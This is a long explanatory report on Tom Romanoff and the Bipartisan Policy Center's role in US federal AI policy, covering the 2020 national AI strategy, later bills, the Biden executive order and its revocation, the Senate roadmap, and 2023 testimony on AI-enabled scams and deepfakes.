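# Tom Romanoff on federal AI legislation at the Bipartisan Policy Center

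## Romanoff, the Bipartisan Policy Center and the national AI strategy, 2018 to 2022

Tom Romanoff is an American technology policy specialist who directed the Technology Project at the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC), a think tank in Washington, D.C. In January 2025 he became Policy Director of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest society of computing educators, researchers and professionals. BPC worked with Congress on artificial intelligence from the first attempt at a national AI strategy, in 2019 and 2020, through the many AI bills of 2023 and 2024. It also took part in debates over data privacy and federal preemption, in which federal law replaces state law on the same subject. Much of BPC's writing on AI is unsigned, so its positions count as Romanoff's own only where he signed or presented them.

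Romanoff came to policy through government computing. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) staff profile *Tom Romanoff*, he helped the United Nations Development Program modernize its data collection and then led IT projects for several federal agencies. He also worked for several years with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, where he published government-wide IT and cybersecurity policy. In TheBridge's *Tom Romanoff*, a questionnaire from his BPC years, he listed his previous job as program manager at Northramp. He holds a master's degree in public policy from Carnegie Mellon University and, according to ACM's *Premiere Computing Society Names Seasoned Technology Policy Strategist as Policy Director* (2025), teaches there as an adjunct professor. Neither BPC's profile nor ACM's announcement gives the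 year he joined BPC, which matters for establishing who did the 2020 work.

### How BPC works

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) is a non-profit that tries to produce proposals both parties can vote for. In *AI Accountability Policy RFC*, a 2023 letter to the Commerce Department, BPC's Technology Project described the method as supplying data, negotiating the details of policy, and giving the parties a place to work together. BPC seeks out "proud partisans" as well as neutral experts. It also believes that good ideas do not become policy by themselves, so it puts effort into networks and persuasion. A partner organization, BPC Action, publicly endorses measures in Congress.

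The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* lists nine companies that financially supported four papers the center published in 2020: Amazon, Palantir, Workday, KPMG, Bank of America, Prudential, Johnson & Johnson, Cotiviti and IEM. Seven of the nine also had employees among the people listed as having informed the papers or commented on them. That list also includes the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three people from the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the industry. The papers favor voluntary standards and more public research money, and firms with a stake in both helped pay for them, though this does not prove that the funders shaped the conclusions.

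### The partnership with Hurd and Kelly

The national strategy began with two House members. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the Subcommittee on Information Technology, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. In 2018, after a series of hearings, they published the report *Rise of the Machines*, which concluded that the United States could not keep its lead in AI without political leadership from Congress and the executive branch.

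Hurd announced a partnership with the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) in October 2019. BPC's *BPC Announces New AI Initiative* set out four areas of work: American leadership in research and adoption, regulation that would protect fairness and privacy without stifling innovation, a skilled workforce, and norms to protect national and economic security. Kelly called the country "woefully underprepared for this technological revolution", as ASME's *Reps. Kelly & Hurd Partner with Bipartisan Policy Center* reported. Hurd pointed to other countries' centralized funding of AI. He was not seeking reelection, so anything he was to carry through the House had to pass before the end of 2020.

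In Senate testimony in November 2023, Romanoff said the work began in 2018, but BPC wrote in its letter of the same year that it began in late 2019. The launch announcement supports the later date. Romanoff may have been counting from Hurd and Kelly's own report.

BPC then held roundtables with officials, companies, civil society groups and academics. Meanwhile, Congress was writing AI bills one at a time. In July 2020, Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, called that activity "very much piecemeal still" (*Congress pushes piecemeal AI bills, two lawmakers press cohesive strategy*, 2020, from Rep. Robin Kelly's office). He hoped the coming strategy would give Congress some focus. Rasser had a tie to the project, since CNAS was BPC's partner on one of the papers.

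### The four white papers

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI and the Workforce* made 25 recommendations on two problems, one of which was a shortage of specialists. More than half of the AI workforce in the United States was born abroad. The private sector was hiring 57% of new computer science PhDs, up from 38% a decade earlier, leaving universities short of instructors. BPC wanted agencies to stop screening out applicants without conventional degrees and Congress to test the use of Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students, for job training.

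The other problem was disruption to everyone else's work. BPC saw each job as a bundle of tasks and expected AI to take over the routine ones. It cited a Brookings Institution estimate that 36 million jobs, about a quarter of US employment, would be highly exposed to automation by 2030. Its most developed remedy was the Lifelong Learning Account. A worker pays in, the employer matches the sum up to a yearly cap, and the worker spends the money on training with a career adviser's help. Several states and cities had tried such accounts and stalled for lack of money, so BPC asked Congress to establish them nationally. It also suggested a tax credit for employers who train staff, because the tax code treated spending on machines and research more generously. BPC expected "creative intelligence", including critical thinking and problem-solving, to be among the skills least likely to be automated,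 but generative AI now does a good deal of both.

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It is the most technical of the four papers. BPC and CSET described machine learning systems as brittle, because they fail in unexpected ways on unfamiliar inputs, and opaque, because even experts struggle to see how they reach a result. The military usually tests a system exhaustively before it enters service, but a machine learning system has too many possible outputs for that. BPC and CSET therefore recommended that defense and intelligence agencies confine such systems largely to uses where safety is not at stake, such as office administration, until much higher standards were within reach. They also wanted talks with China and Russia on crisis communications, to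 lower the risk that an AI system would set off an unintended escalation.

BPC and CSET's proposal on computer chips was the most forceful in the series. China could not build the machines that make advanced chips, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan produced the large majority of the most specialized machines. Export rules already covered the key equipment, but officials decided case by case and approved most licenses, and China had reached chips with features as small as 14 nanometers. BPC and CSET wanted the three governments to deny licenses by default. They estimated that consistent enforcement would limit China to 65-nanometer chips for AI, at 25 times the cost of using the best available. They argued that equipment makers need not lose revenue because chip production and equipment sales would move to other countries, though this holds only if factories elsewhere expand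 to fill the gap.

*Cementing American Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, which the Bipartisan Policy Center wrote with CNAS, covered research funding and computing power. Federal research spending had fallen from about 1.2% of GDP in 1976 to about 0.7% in 2018. Federal funding for AI research was roughly $4 billion for unclassified defense work, with nearly $1 billion more requested for everything else. The two organizations proposed raising the total about fivefold, to $25 billion a year by fiscal year 2025. They also asked Congress to convene a task force on a National Compute and Data Resource, a shared pool of government computers and datasets, because university researchers could no longer afford the computing that AI experiments need.

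In *AI and Ethics*, the last of the papers, the Bipartisan Policy Center argued that regulation should build on existing rules where possible and vary with the use and its risks. It favored voluntary standards for fairness and bias, more research on both, and greater diversity among AI developers. It also asked Congress for a federal data privacy law and public benchmark datasets, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, noted in *Bipartisan Policy Center Calls for AI Regulation, Data Privacy Law* (2020). EPIC agreed about the privacy law, but it recommends a mandatory baseline for technical standards, while the center wanted them to be optional. Much of the later dispute over AI legislation is also about whether standards should be mandatory.

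### H.Res. 1250

The effect of these proposals depended on the form Congress gave them. A bill becomes law when the House and Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber override a veto. A law can bind companies, agencies and states. A president can also act alone through an executive order, which instructs federal agencies and lasts until a president revokes it. Agencies issue guidance that explains how they read the law or recommends good practice, and companies can often decline to follow it. A resolution of the kind Hurd and Kelly used is weaker than any of these, because it records an opinion of Congress, or of one chamber, that nobody outside has to obey.

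They first introduced a concurrent resolution, which both chambers would have had to adopt. It had 14 cosponsors, eight Democrats and six Republicans, and made no progress after its introduction on September 16, 2020, according to ProPublica's *H.CON.RES.116* (2020). Hurd was still "twisting arms" for support a week later, according to *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (2020), from Rep. Robin Kelly's office. He wanted to leave the next couple of Congresses a framework for debating the specifics.

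A House-only version followed on December 4 and passed four days later. According to the record of the U.S. House of Representatives, Rep. Paul Tonko of New York asked for unanimous consent to release the measure from the six committees that held it and consider it immediately, and nobody objected. ProPublica's *H.RES.1250* (2020) lists eight cosponsors, four from each party. The lack of objection is little evidence of how many members would have voted to pay for the measure.

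*H. Res. 1250* (2020), a U.S. House of Representatives resolution, named five principles for a national AI strategy: global leadership; a prepared workforce; national security; effective research and development; and ethics, reduced bias, fairness and privacy. The last four each correspond to one of BPC's papers. The section on global leadership is a single sentence. BPC later wrote that the House had incorporated several of its recommendations, and a comparison of the texts confirms this, though the House left out the firmest commitments.

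| Subject | BPC's papers of 2020 | H.Res. 1250 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research money | $25 billion a year by fiscal year 2025 | More investment, with no sum |
| Shared computing | Congress should convene a task force to establish a national resource | Congress "should consider" establishing one |
| Chipmaking equipment | Presume denial of export licenses, jointly with Japan and the Netherlands | Export controls "will be important policy tools"; work with allies against misuse |
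| Retraining | Lifelong Learning Accounts; consider a tax credit for employers | Assess current programs; support on-the-job training |
| Privacy | Enact a federal law | Committees should "advance Federal privacy reforms" |

BPC and CSET wanted the military to keep machine learning out of critical uses until it met higher standards of "reliability, interpretability, and security". The House kept the recommendation but replaced "interpretability" with "interoperability". The change, whether deliberate or accidental, removed the requirement that people be able to understand how a system reaches its output and substituted one that systems work with each other.

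The resolution therefore gave Hurd and Kelly's program the formal backing of one chamber, but it provided no money, created no office and placed no duty on any agency or company. MeriTalk's *National AI Strategy Bill Clears the House* counted 78 actions in it and, despite the headline, correctly called it non-binding. In comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Bipartisan Policy Center fairly claimed a "central role" in the strategy but wrongly described H.Res. 1250 as a concurrent resolution, which would imply that the Senate had a part in it. By 2023 the center was presenting the resolution and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, a separate statute, as the two statements of the national strategy, although only the act had the force of law.

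### Romanoff's part and his program of 2022

Romanoff has spoken of the national strategy as something "we" did, meaning the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC), but no published credit connects him with the work. In the acknowledgements, BPC thanked Jordan LaPier, Michele Nellenbach, Matt Sifert, John Soroushian, Jason Fichtner and Meron Yohannes for their insights, and three others for design and further help. It did not mention Romanoff or say who led the project. Jason Grumet, BPC's president, spoke for the center at the August 2020 event with Hurd and Kelly and when the resolution passed. Romanoff most likely inherited the strategy as director and used "we" to mean the institution, although his absence from the acknowledgements does not prove that he had no part in the work. When TheBridge asked him to name the most tech-savvy lawmaker, he chose Hurd, one of the strategy's sponsors, who he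 said had "done so much for tech in government".

Romanoff's own views are easier to establish from August 2022, when he published *Where Bipartisan Opportunities Exist for Tech Reform* (Romanoff, 2022) in *The Ripon Forum* (Vol. 56, No. 3), a magazine with a largely Republican readership. He expected Republicans to win the House that autumn, as they did, and to investigate bias against conservatives online. Few Democrats shared that interest. They preferred antitrust, and he thought they would pursue it through federal agencies if they lost the House. He saw one possible opening for bipartisan work on harmful content in reforming Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

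He put more hope in three other subjects. The hardest was a national privacy law, which Congress had been trying to pass for six sessions. Romanoff called this failure "the root of techlash", the public backlash against large technology companies, and thought a federal privacy law would help many other technology bills. Because China, the European Union and a growing number of states were writing their own rules, people's privacy depended on where they were, and companies faced rising compliance costs. Cybersecurity was easier because Congress had already passed bipartisan laws on it. He suggested digital identification to combat online fraud, training for security workers and a safer digital supply chain.

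The third was public money for research. Romanoff argued, as BPC and CNAS had in 2020, that government laboratories had produced technologies such as the internet and could do so again. He mentioned AI once in the article, listing it with quantum computing, 6G and high-capacity batteries as a field that deserved funding, and proposed no rules for it.

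## AI bills, the Biden executive order and the Senate roadmap, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Congress and the White House were looking for ways to regulate AI. In the spring of 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked the public how developers and users of AI should account for the safety and fairness of their systems. The Technology Project replied that June with a letter. No individual signed it, but it details how Romanoff's team thought AI law should work.

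### Rules for uses of AI

In the letter, the Bipartisan Policy Center recommended that Congress pass one or more AI laws with broad requirements sufficient to protect civil rights, and direct federal agencies to work out the details in regulations. The requirements would be stricter for riskier uses of a system. BPC did not want the rules to prohibit uses with both high risks and high rewards. It conceded that the United States still had "an open question" about which uses those were, so its proposal left the most contentious decision to later negotiation.

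BPC expected most uses of AI to need a mix of hard law (binding rules) and soft law (standards, guidance and voluntary frameworks). Its main example of soft law was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in full in January 2023. BPC had sent NIST three sets of comments during the drafting. In the second, it warned that companies would need "more substantial incentives" to adopt a voluntary framework.

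The letter also drew on BPC's work on impact assessments, which are documented reviews of an AI system's risks and effects. In 2022 BPC held four meetings with experts from universities, civil society, government and industry. The experts wanted organizations to repeat the assessments throughout a system's life, involve people other than computer scientists, and examine security and explainability as well as accuracy. They generally preferred to pilot a voluntary framework before anyone considered binding rules. By June 2023, BPC reported, the spread of generative AI had led experts in several sectors to recommend legislation "sooner rather than later".

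Suppose a company wants to use software that ranks job applicants. Under BPC's model, Congress would require that automated hiring tools not discriminate and that employers be able to show this. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, would specify what employers must measure and how often. The employer would have strict duties for the ranking software because it affects who gets a job, but few for software that only schedules interviews. The employer could follow NIST's framework or an international standard in its review to help show compliance.

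The employer would first assess the tool before using it. It would ask what data the vendor had trained the tool on, because a system trained on past hiring decisions can predict them accurately and reproduce their bias. It would assess the tool again after some months of use. If the tool put forward 50% of the men who applied and 30% of the women, the women's rate would be 0.6 of the men's. Federal guidelines in force in 2023 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so the employer would have to find the cause and fix the tool or stop using it. The employer would also reassess the tool when the vendor updated it or when using it for a different kind of job. New York City already required bias audits of some hiring tools, but no federal AI law explicitly required audits or impact assessments.

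The European Union was then drafting its AI Act along similar lines. According to Roll Call's *Europe's approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US* (2023), the draft classed recruitment tools as high-risk and provided for monitoring throughout their life cycles. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer scientist, objected that anything above the lowest category would need "a permission slip from the government". In its letter, BPC asked for documentation and testing and did not propose licenses, so his objection largely does not apply to its model.

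Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raised a more serious difficulty. He argued that rules for applications suited systems that did one thing, but the same chatbot can give medical advice or write a screenplay. A law on uses can still cover an employer who ranks applicants with a chatbot, but it is less effective against dangers that arise from the model itself, whatever its users intend.

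BPC's model also relies heavily on agencies. Romanoff said in October 2023 that new rules take time, because agencies must collect comments and hold votes, and that there was "still not a good sense of authorities and jurisdictions". In June 2024 the Supreme Court made this approach harder by ruling that courts should no longer defer to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. The kind of law BPC wanted would now have to specify more carefully what it leaves agencies to decide.

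### "Hurry up and wait"

Romanoff discussed the bills in a talk on October 31, 2023 to members of Research!America, an alliance that campaigns for medical research. The invitation, Research!America's *Alliance Discussion with Tom Romanoff, Bipartisan Policy Center* (2023), asked whether calls to regulate AI would lead anywhere, "or has that ship sailed?" His slides, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Presentation to Research America on AI* (2023), included the heading "Congress's Hurry Up and Wait Approach".

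Romanoff counted about 43 AI-related bills introduced or reintroduced in that Congress. Most dealt with risk assessment and transparency. The next largest group would require or restrict features of online platforms, or expose the operators of online tools to product liability. The bills that attracted the most attention concerned elections, deepfakes and how platforms rank content. Most of the bills began in the Senate and the "vast majority" were bipartisan, although he noted that some partisan lines had emerged.

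These figures measured interest better than the prospects of a law, because a bill with sponsors from both parties may still never reach a vote. Some proposals were also modest. A week earlier, the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023) had listed bills that would create task forces and commission reports. The institute noted that a president can usually set up such bodies without Congress, and that some of the proposals seemed to overlap with work already under way.

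Other bills would have created real duties, including one that John Thune, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced with Democratic support. Thune (2023) described its two aims as transparency for consumers and "risk-based oversight of high-impact AI applications", which is close to what BPC had recommended in June. He also wanted to keep the "light-touch approach" that the United States had taken to the internet. The bill did not become law.

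Much of the waiting was for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader. Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) reported that Schumer had announced a framework and a new legislative process in June with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds. The process centered on closed "Insight Forums" with outside experts, and the senators were still holding them when Romanoff spoke.

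### Biden's executive order

President Biden acted first, signing the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence on October 30, 2023, the day before the talk. Romanoff's slide described the order as "expansive". The Bipartisan Policy Center's unsigned *Key Takeaways*, which discussed the order at greater length, called it a "significant step" and presented it as consistent with the strategy behind H.Res. 1250.

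Unlike that resolution, the order put duties on companies. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government how they trained, secured and tested them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm. The requirement applied at first to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, whatever their eventual use, so it covered some of what rules for particular applications would miss. Biden imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense.

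Most of the other provisions were instructions to agencies. Bipartisan Policy Center staff highlighted training for civil rights investigators on algorithmic discrimination, guidelines for employers, easier immigration for AI specialists, and a plan to recruit more of them into government. They also noted testing facilities for threats to critical infrastructure, guidance on labelling AI-made content, and a National AI Research Resource. This resource closely resembled the shared computing pool that BPC had proposed in 2020.

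BPC then warned that executive orders "are not etched in stone", since a later president can revoke them and Congress can nullify them. BPC thought the order alone would not be enough to protect national security or consumers' privacy, and that Congress would have to act. It added that orders are hard to carry out, "with less than 40% of the mandated actions verifiably implemented".

That figure almost certainly comes from Stanford University. The wording is close to that of *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), a white paper from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The same researchers, Lawrence, Cui and Ho, published a fuller version in 2023, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. They examined 45 requirements in two executive orders from Trump's first term and in the AI in Government Act of 2020. They searched public documents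 in October and November 2022 and could confirm that the government had carried out fewer than 40% of them. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish AI plans had not done so.

The figure covered two executive orders and a statute, not executive orders in general, as BPC's sentence seems to suggest. It therefore cannot be used to show that Congress gets better results from agencies than a president does. Lawrence and colleagues also acknowledged that a lack of public evidence does not prove an agency did nothing. They attributed the failures to vague mandates and to shortages of expertise, staff and committed leadership. A new statute would face the same problems unless Congress also paid for the people to carry it out.

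Biden's own order started much better. The White House announced that agencies had completed all 21 requirements of the first stage, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* verified full implementation or substantive progress on 19 of them. The high rate is unsurprising, because these were early tasks that the White House had already declared finished. By the order's first anniversary, the administration was reporting that agencies had met all of about 150 requirements, according to a contributor to a Brookings collection of expert comments (2024).

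Guidance that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in March 2024 was the most useful product for someone in the job applicant's position. It presumed that certain government uses of AI, including pre-employment screening, affected people's rights. Agencies had to test such systems in realistic conditions and look for and reduce disparities between demographic groups. This was much like BPC's model in practice, but it bound only federal agencies, and private employers had no equivalent duty.

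### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he told officials to review the work done under it and to suspend or change whatever conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to AI.

After compulsory reporting for large models ended, Trump eventually introduced voluntary measures. In June 2026 he signed an order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review, as the sponsors of a new House draft noted in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On September 29 leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord with him on the safety of such models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

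The rules for the government's own use of AI lasted better. In April 2025 OMB replaced Biden's guidance with its own version, which kept testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses. Agencies must still appoint chief AI officers and manage risks, according to the Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation*. In December 2025 OMB added procurement and transparency requirements for generative AI. Under the Biden guidance, 42 agencies had already filed compliance plans, and 37 of them mentioned an internal body to govern AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*.

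The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST to test advanced models, also continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's Risk Management Framework predated Biden's order and did not depend on it. Trump first required public inventories of agencies' AI uses in 2020, and Congress wrote that requirement into the defense authorization act for 2023, so no president can end the inventories by revoking an order.

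In November 2024, Brookings suggested that the order's principles might survive a repeal because so much of the work took place inside agencies. This was true of the agencies' own systems. BPC's warning proved correct about the duty the order had placed on private companies, because that duty rested on the president's authority alone and no law replaced it.

### The Senate roadmap

Schumer's Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group finished its work on May 15, 2024 with a 31-page document, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). More than 150 experts had taken part in its nine forums. The group proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development, a sum first suggested by a national security commission in 2021. It referred most other subjects to the Senate's committees. Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024)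 reported that some measures could be years away.

BPC enthusiastically welcomed the Senate roadmap in an unsigned piece, *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate*, which said that the importance of funding NIST's part of the work "cannot be overstated". BPC also wanted Congress to budget for AI separately from general government IT, so that agencies would not neglect the security of their older systems to pay for new AI projects. This advice fits Romanoff's years of experience in federal IT, though nothing identifies him as its source.

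BPC also asked for federal data in a form that AI systems can easily use. A year earlier it had told NTIA that researchers spend up to 80% of their time preparing data, and had proposed that NIST develop a standard for datasets similar to a nutrition label. Its proposals for the government's workforce were an AmeriCorps program on AI literacy, loans of skilled staff between agencies, and more people for the statistical agencies. It praised the roadmap's plan to recruit through the U.S. Digital Service and the Presidential Management Fellows. In early 2025 Trump turned the Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service, the base of his cost-cutting campaign, and abolished the fellows program.

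On health care, BPC said legislation must include guardrails to protect patients. It also repeated its call for a privacy law, but not the June 2023 recommendation for a general AI governance law, even though the roadmap did not include one.

Civil society groups complained mainly about that omission in the reactions collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums a "stalling tactic" and the proposals "no substitute for enforceable law". Calli Schroeder of EPIC thought the senators had written a plan for developing AI, not regulating it. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that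 compromise had removed corporate accountability before any bill existed.

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was more specific about the missing rules. He wanted notice for people when AI helps make decisions about them, mandatory audits, a human alternative, and the withdrawal of systems whose discrimination can't be corrected. BPC's 2023 letter had supported some of this, including binding requirements and repeated assessments for risky uses such as hiring. The two organizations differed more over prohibition. Venzke wanted standards for deciding when a use is too dangerous to allow, while BPC worried about losing high-reward uses. BPC's earlier position on the need for some enforceable duties was closer to the critics' than its praise for the roadmap suggested.

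The senators could answer that they had never set out to write a bill, since the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group described its purpose as complementing the committees' usual work. This is a fair account of how Congress operates, but the roadmap's value then depended on what the committees did next, and Kak and Myers West had warned that time for legislation was running out.

### Congress since the roadmap

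A bipartisan House task force published a 273-page report in December 2024. On December 17, BPC Action urged the House to keep the task force going. The Center for AI Policy's *Hill Op-Ed* (2025) criticized the report for using the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote, and argued that two years of deliberation called for "decisive action". The 118th Congress ended without passing a general AI law.

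Like its predecessor, the 119th Congress has not passed a broad AI law. The most prominent AI measure it has enacted is the narrow Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Annual defense acts have also carried AI provisions, chiefly for the military. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would write existing federal AI programs into statute. That would protect them from the kind of revocation that ended Biden's order.

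By September 2026, members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, Lau and colleagues reported. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute found an appetite for regulation among members of the incoming Congress. But any bill could face a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, he pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026).

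Bipartisan support for AI legislation no longer implies a single policy direction. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes one possible alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to constrain AI companies and slow development, and another of pragmatists in both parties who want faster adoption. BPC's program of research funding, worker training and rules scaled to risk fits better with the pragmatists' goals.

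## The November 2023 Senate testimony on AI-enabled scams and deepfakes

On November 16, 2023, while Schumer's forums were still under way, Romanoff testified to the Senate Special Committee on Aging about the harm that AI-enabled scams were already causing. The committee studies problems that affect older Americans but cannot send bills to the Senate floor. Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, chaired it, and Mike Braun, an Indiana Republican, was the ranking member. The committee's official transcript, *Modern Scams* (2024), lists three other witnesses: Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer whom scammers had targeted; Steve Weisman, who teaches white-collar crime at Bentley University and runs the website Scamicide; and Tahir Ekin, a Texas State University professor who studies health care fraud detection.

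Schildhorn spoke first. A caller who sounded like his son Brett, in tears, said he had crashed into a pregnant woman's car and was in jail. Someone claiming to be a public defender named Barry Goldstein called next, and then someone claiming to be from the courthouse told Schildhorn to post $9,000 of a $90,000 bail. Goldstein wanted him to deposit the cash at a kiosk, which Schildhorn later learned would have converted it to Bitcoin. The calls took two minutes in total. Schildhorn avoided the scam because he called his daughter-in-law, and his real son then called him on video. The police would not help because he had lost no money.

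Schildhorn got the call in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. According to The Hill's *AI driving more sophisticated scams, tech scholars tell lawmakers* (2023), he inferred that the voice was a clone because he could think of no other explanation, and as far as he knew, nobody had caught the caller. His case is still a good test of the remedies the witnesses proposed.

In his spoken statement, Romanoff dated BPC's work on the national AI strategy to 2019, not to 2018 as in his written testimony.

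### What generative AI changes for a scammer

In *Testimony on Modern Scams*, Romanoff (2023) argued that generative AI increases the "quality, quantity, and targeting capabilities" of fraud. A scammer abroad can use it to write fluent English or imitate another person's voice. Software can run many conversations at once and use victims' social media posts to personalize them. Romanoff added that unclear laws and the international origins of many scams leave criminals with little risk of getting caught.

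Later research supports him on phishing, in which a scammer poses as a trusted sender to obtain money or information. The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) cites a finding that 54% of recipients clicked on personalized phishing emails that AI produced without human help. Emails by human experts had the same rate, and generic phishing emails had a rate of 12%. These rates don't measure losses, but criminals can now get emails this effective without paying an expert.

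Romanoff named five risks to older adults. Criminals could impersonate people and mislead the public with deepfakes, imitate the writing style of someone the victim knows, forge photographs and documents for false identities, move financial markets with invented news, and automate long-standing romance and lottery scams. The market risk is the least specific to older adults, since invented news would hurt investors of any age.

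Later cases closely match several of the others. Steve Beauchamp, 82, lost more than $690,000 after watching a deepfake of Elon Musk promote an investment. Abigail Ruvalcaba, 66, believed she was in a relationship with the actor Steve Burton. She sent a scammer over $81,000 and then most of the proceeds from selling her home.

Romanoff described every branch of AI as still "Artificial Narrow Intelligence", able to do a given task but not to match people across different fields. He focused on harms people cause by using AI and did not discuss humans losing control of it. "Narrow" no longer describes the best general-purpose models, which have since learned to complete software projects that take skilled people a day or more and to prove open mathematical conjectures.

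### His figures

Several of Romanoff's numbers do not match their sources. He said that Americans lost $3.5 billion to online fraud in 2020 and that losses had "tripled to nearly $9 billion" by 2022, but $9 billion is only about two and a half times $3.5 billion. He attributed the figures to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose totals also include scams that reach people by telephone and other means.

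His evidence on voice cloning came from the security company McAfee. He said one in four people surveyed had experienced an AI voice scam. In McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), that quarter combines the 10% who said they had been targeted with the 15% who knew someone else who had. Respondents were also poorly placed to judge whether a call involved AI, since 70% doubted they could tell a cloned voice from a real one. Another reason for caution about the figure is that McAfee sells protection against such scams.

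Romanoff also said the survey took place before ChatGPT was in wide use, but McAfee ran it from April 13 to 19, 2023, and by his own account ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in February. He later told Casey that the claim about cloning a voice from three seconds of audio dated from 2020, but McAfee's researchers tested cloning tools in April 2023 and needed three to four seconds of audio for a clone they rated an 85% match. He was right that the technology is older than ChatGPT, since McAfee's chief technology officer had demonstrated deepfakes at a conference in 2019.

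Romanoff also reversed a statistic when he said that 68% of Generation X and Baby Boomers did not use AI. He did not name the survey, but Salesforce (2023) had reported that 68% of the people who did not use generative AI belonged to those generations. The two statements are equivalent only if the survey had as many non-users as older respondents. Generation X was also a poor guide to "the elderly community", because its youngest members were in their early forties.

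Romanoff warned senators that AI was not behind all of these scams, and that it would be misleading to equate total fraud losses with the rise of generative AI. Later data support his warning. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, of which $893 million, or about 4%, involved AI, according to the Senate Special Committee on Aging staff. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office gave a similar share for older people, more than $350 million of nearly $8 billion, in a release that Capitol Releases republished. The true share of losses involving AI is probably higher, because victims often cannot know whether software wrote a message or generated a voice.

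Winters (2026) was less careful. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Ben Winters*, he wrote for the Consumer Federation of America that losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available, though he accepted that AI was not the only cause. He cites FBI figures of $3.5 billion for 2019, $6.9 billion for 2021, $12.5 billion for 2023 and $20.87 billion for 2025. The dollar increases got larger over each two-year period, but the growth rate fell from 97% in the first period, before ChatGPT existed, to 81% in the second and 67% in the third.

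Better data would help settle how much AI adds to fraud. At the end of the 2023 hearing, Casey promised to ask the FTC to track the use of AI in its fraud database. In July 2026, the FTC still did not separate investment scams that used deepfakes from other investment scams, according to *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026).

### Detection and watermarks

Romanoff thought software that recognizes and labels deepfakes was promising, but expected an "arms race" between the people who make fakes and the people who detect them. One common way of making deepfakes itself relies on detection. A generative adversarial network pairs a program that produces images with another that classifies them as real or fake. The first program uses each rejection to improve, until the second can no longer tell the difference. A criminal who can run a published detector repeatedly can use it in place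 of the second program, so publishing a good detector also gives forgers a way to improve their fakes.

With watermarking, the company that makes an AI tool adds a hidden signal to everything the tool produces, and other software looks for that signal to identify AI-made content. Romanoff told Casey that this would help against "opportunists", who use whatever tool is at hand. Programs built for fraud would leave the watermark out, so a recording without one is not necessarily genuine.

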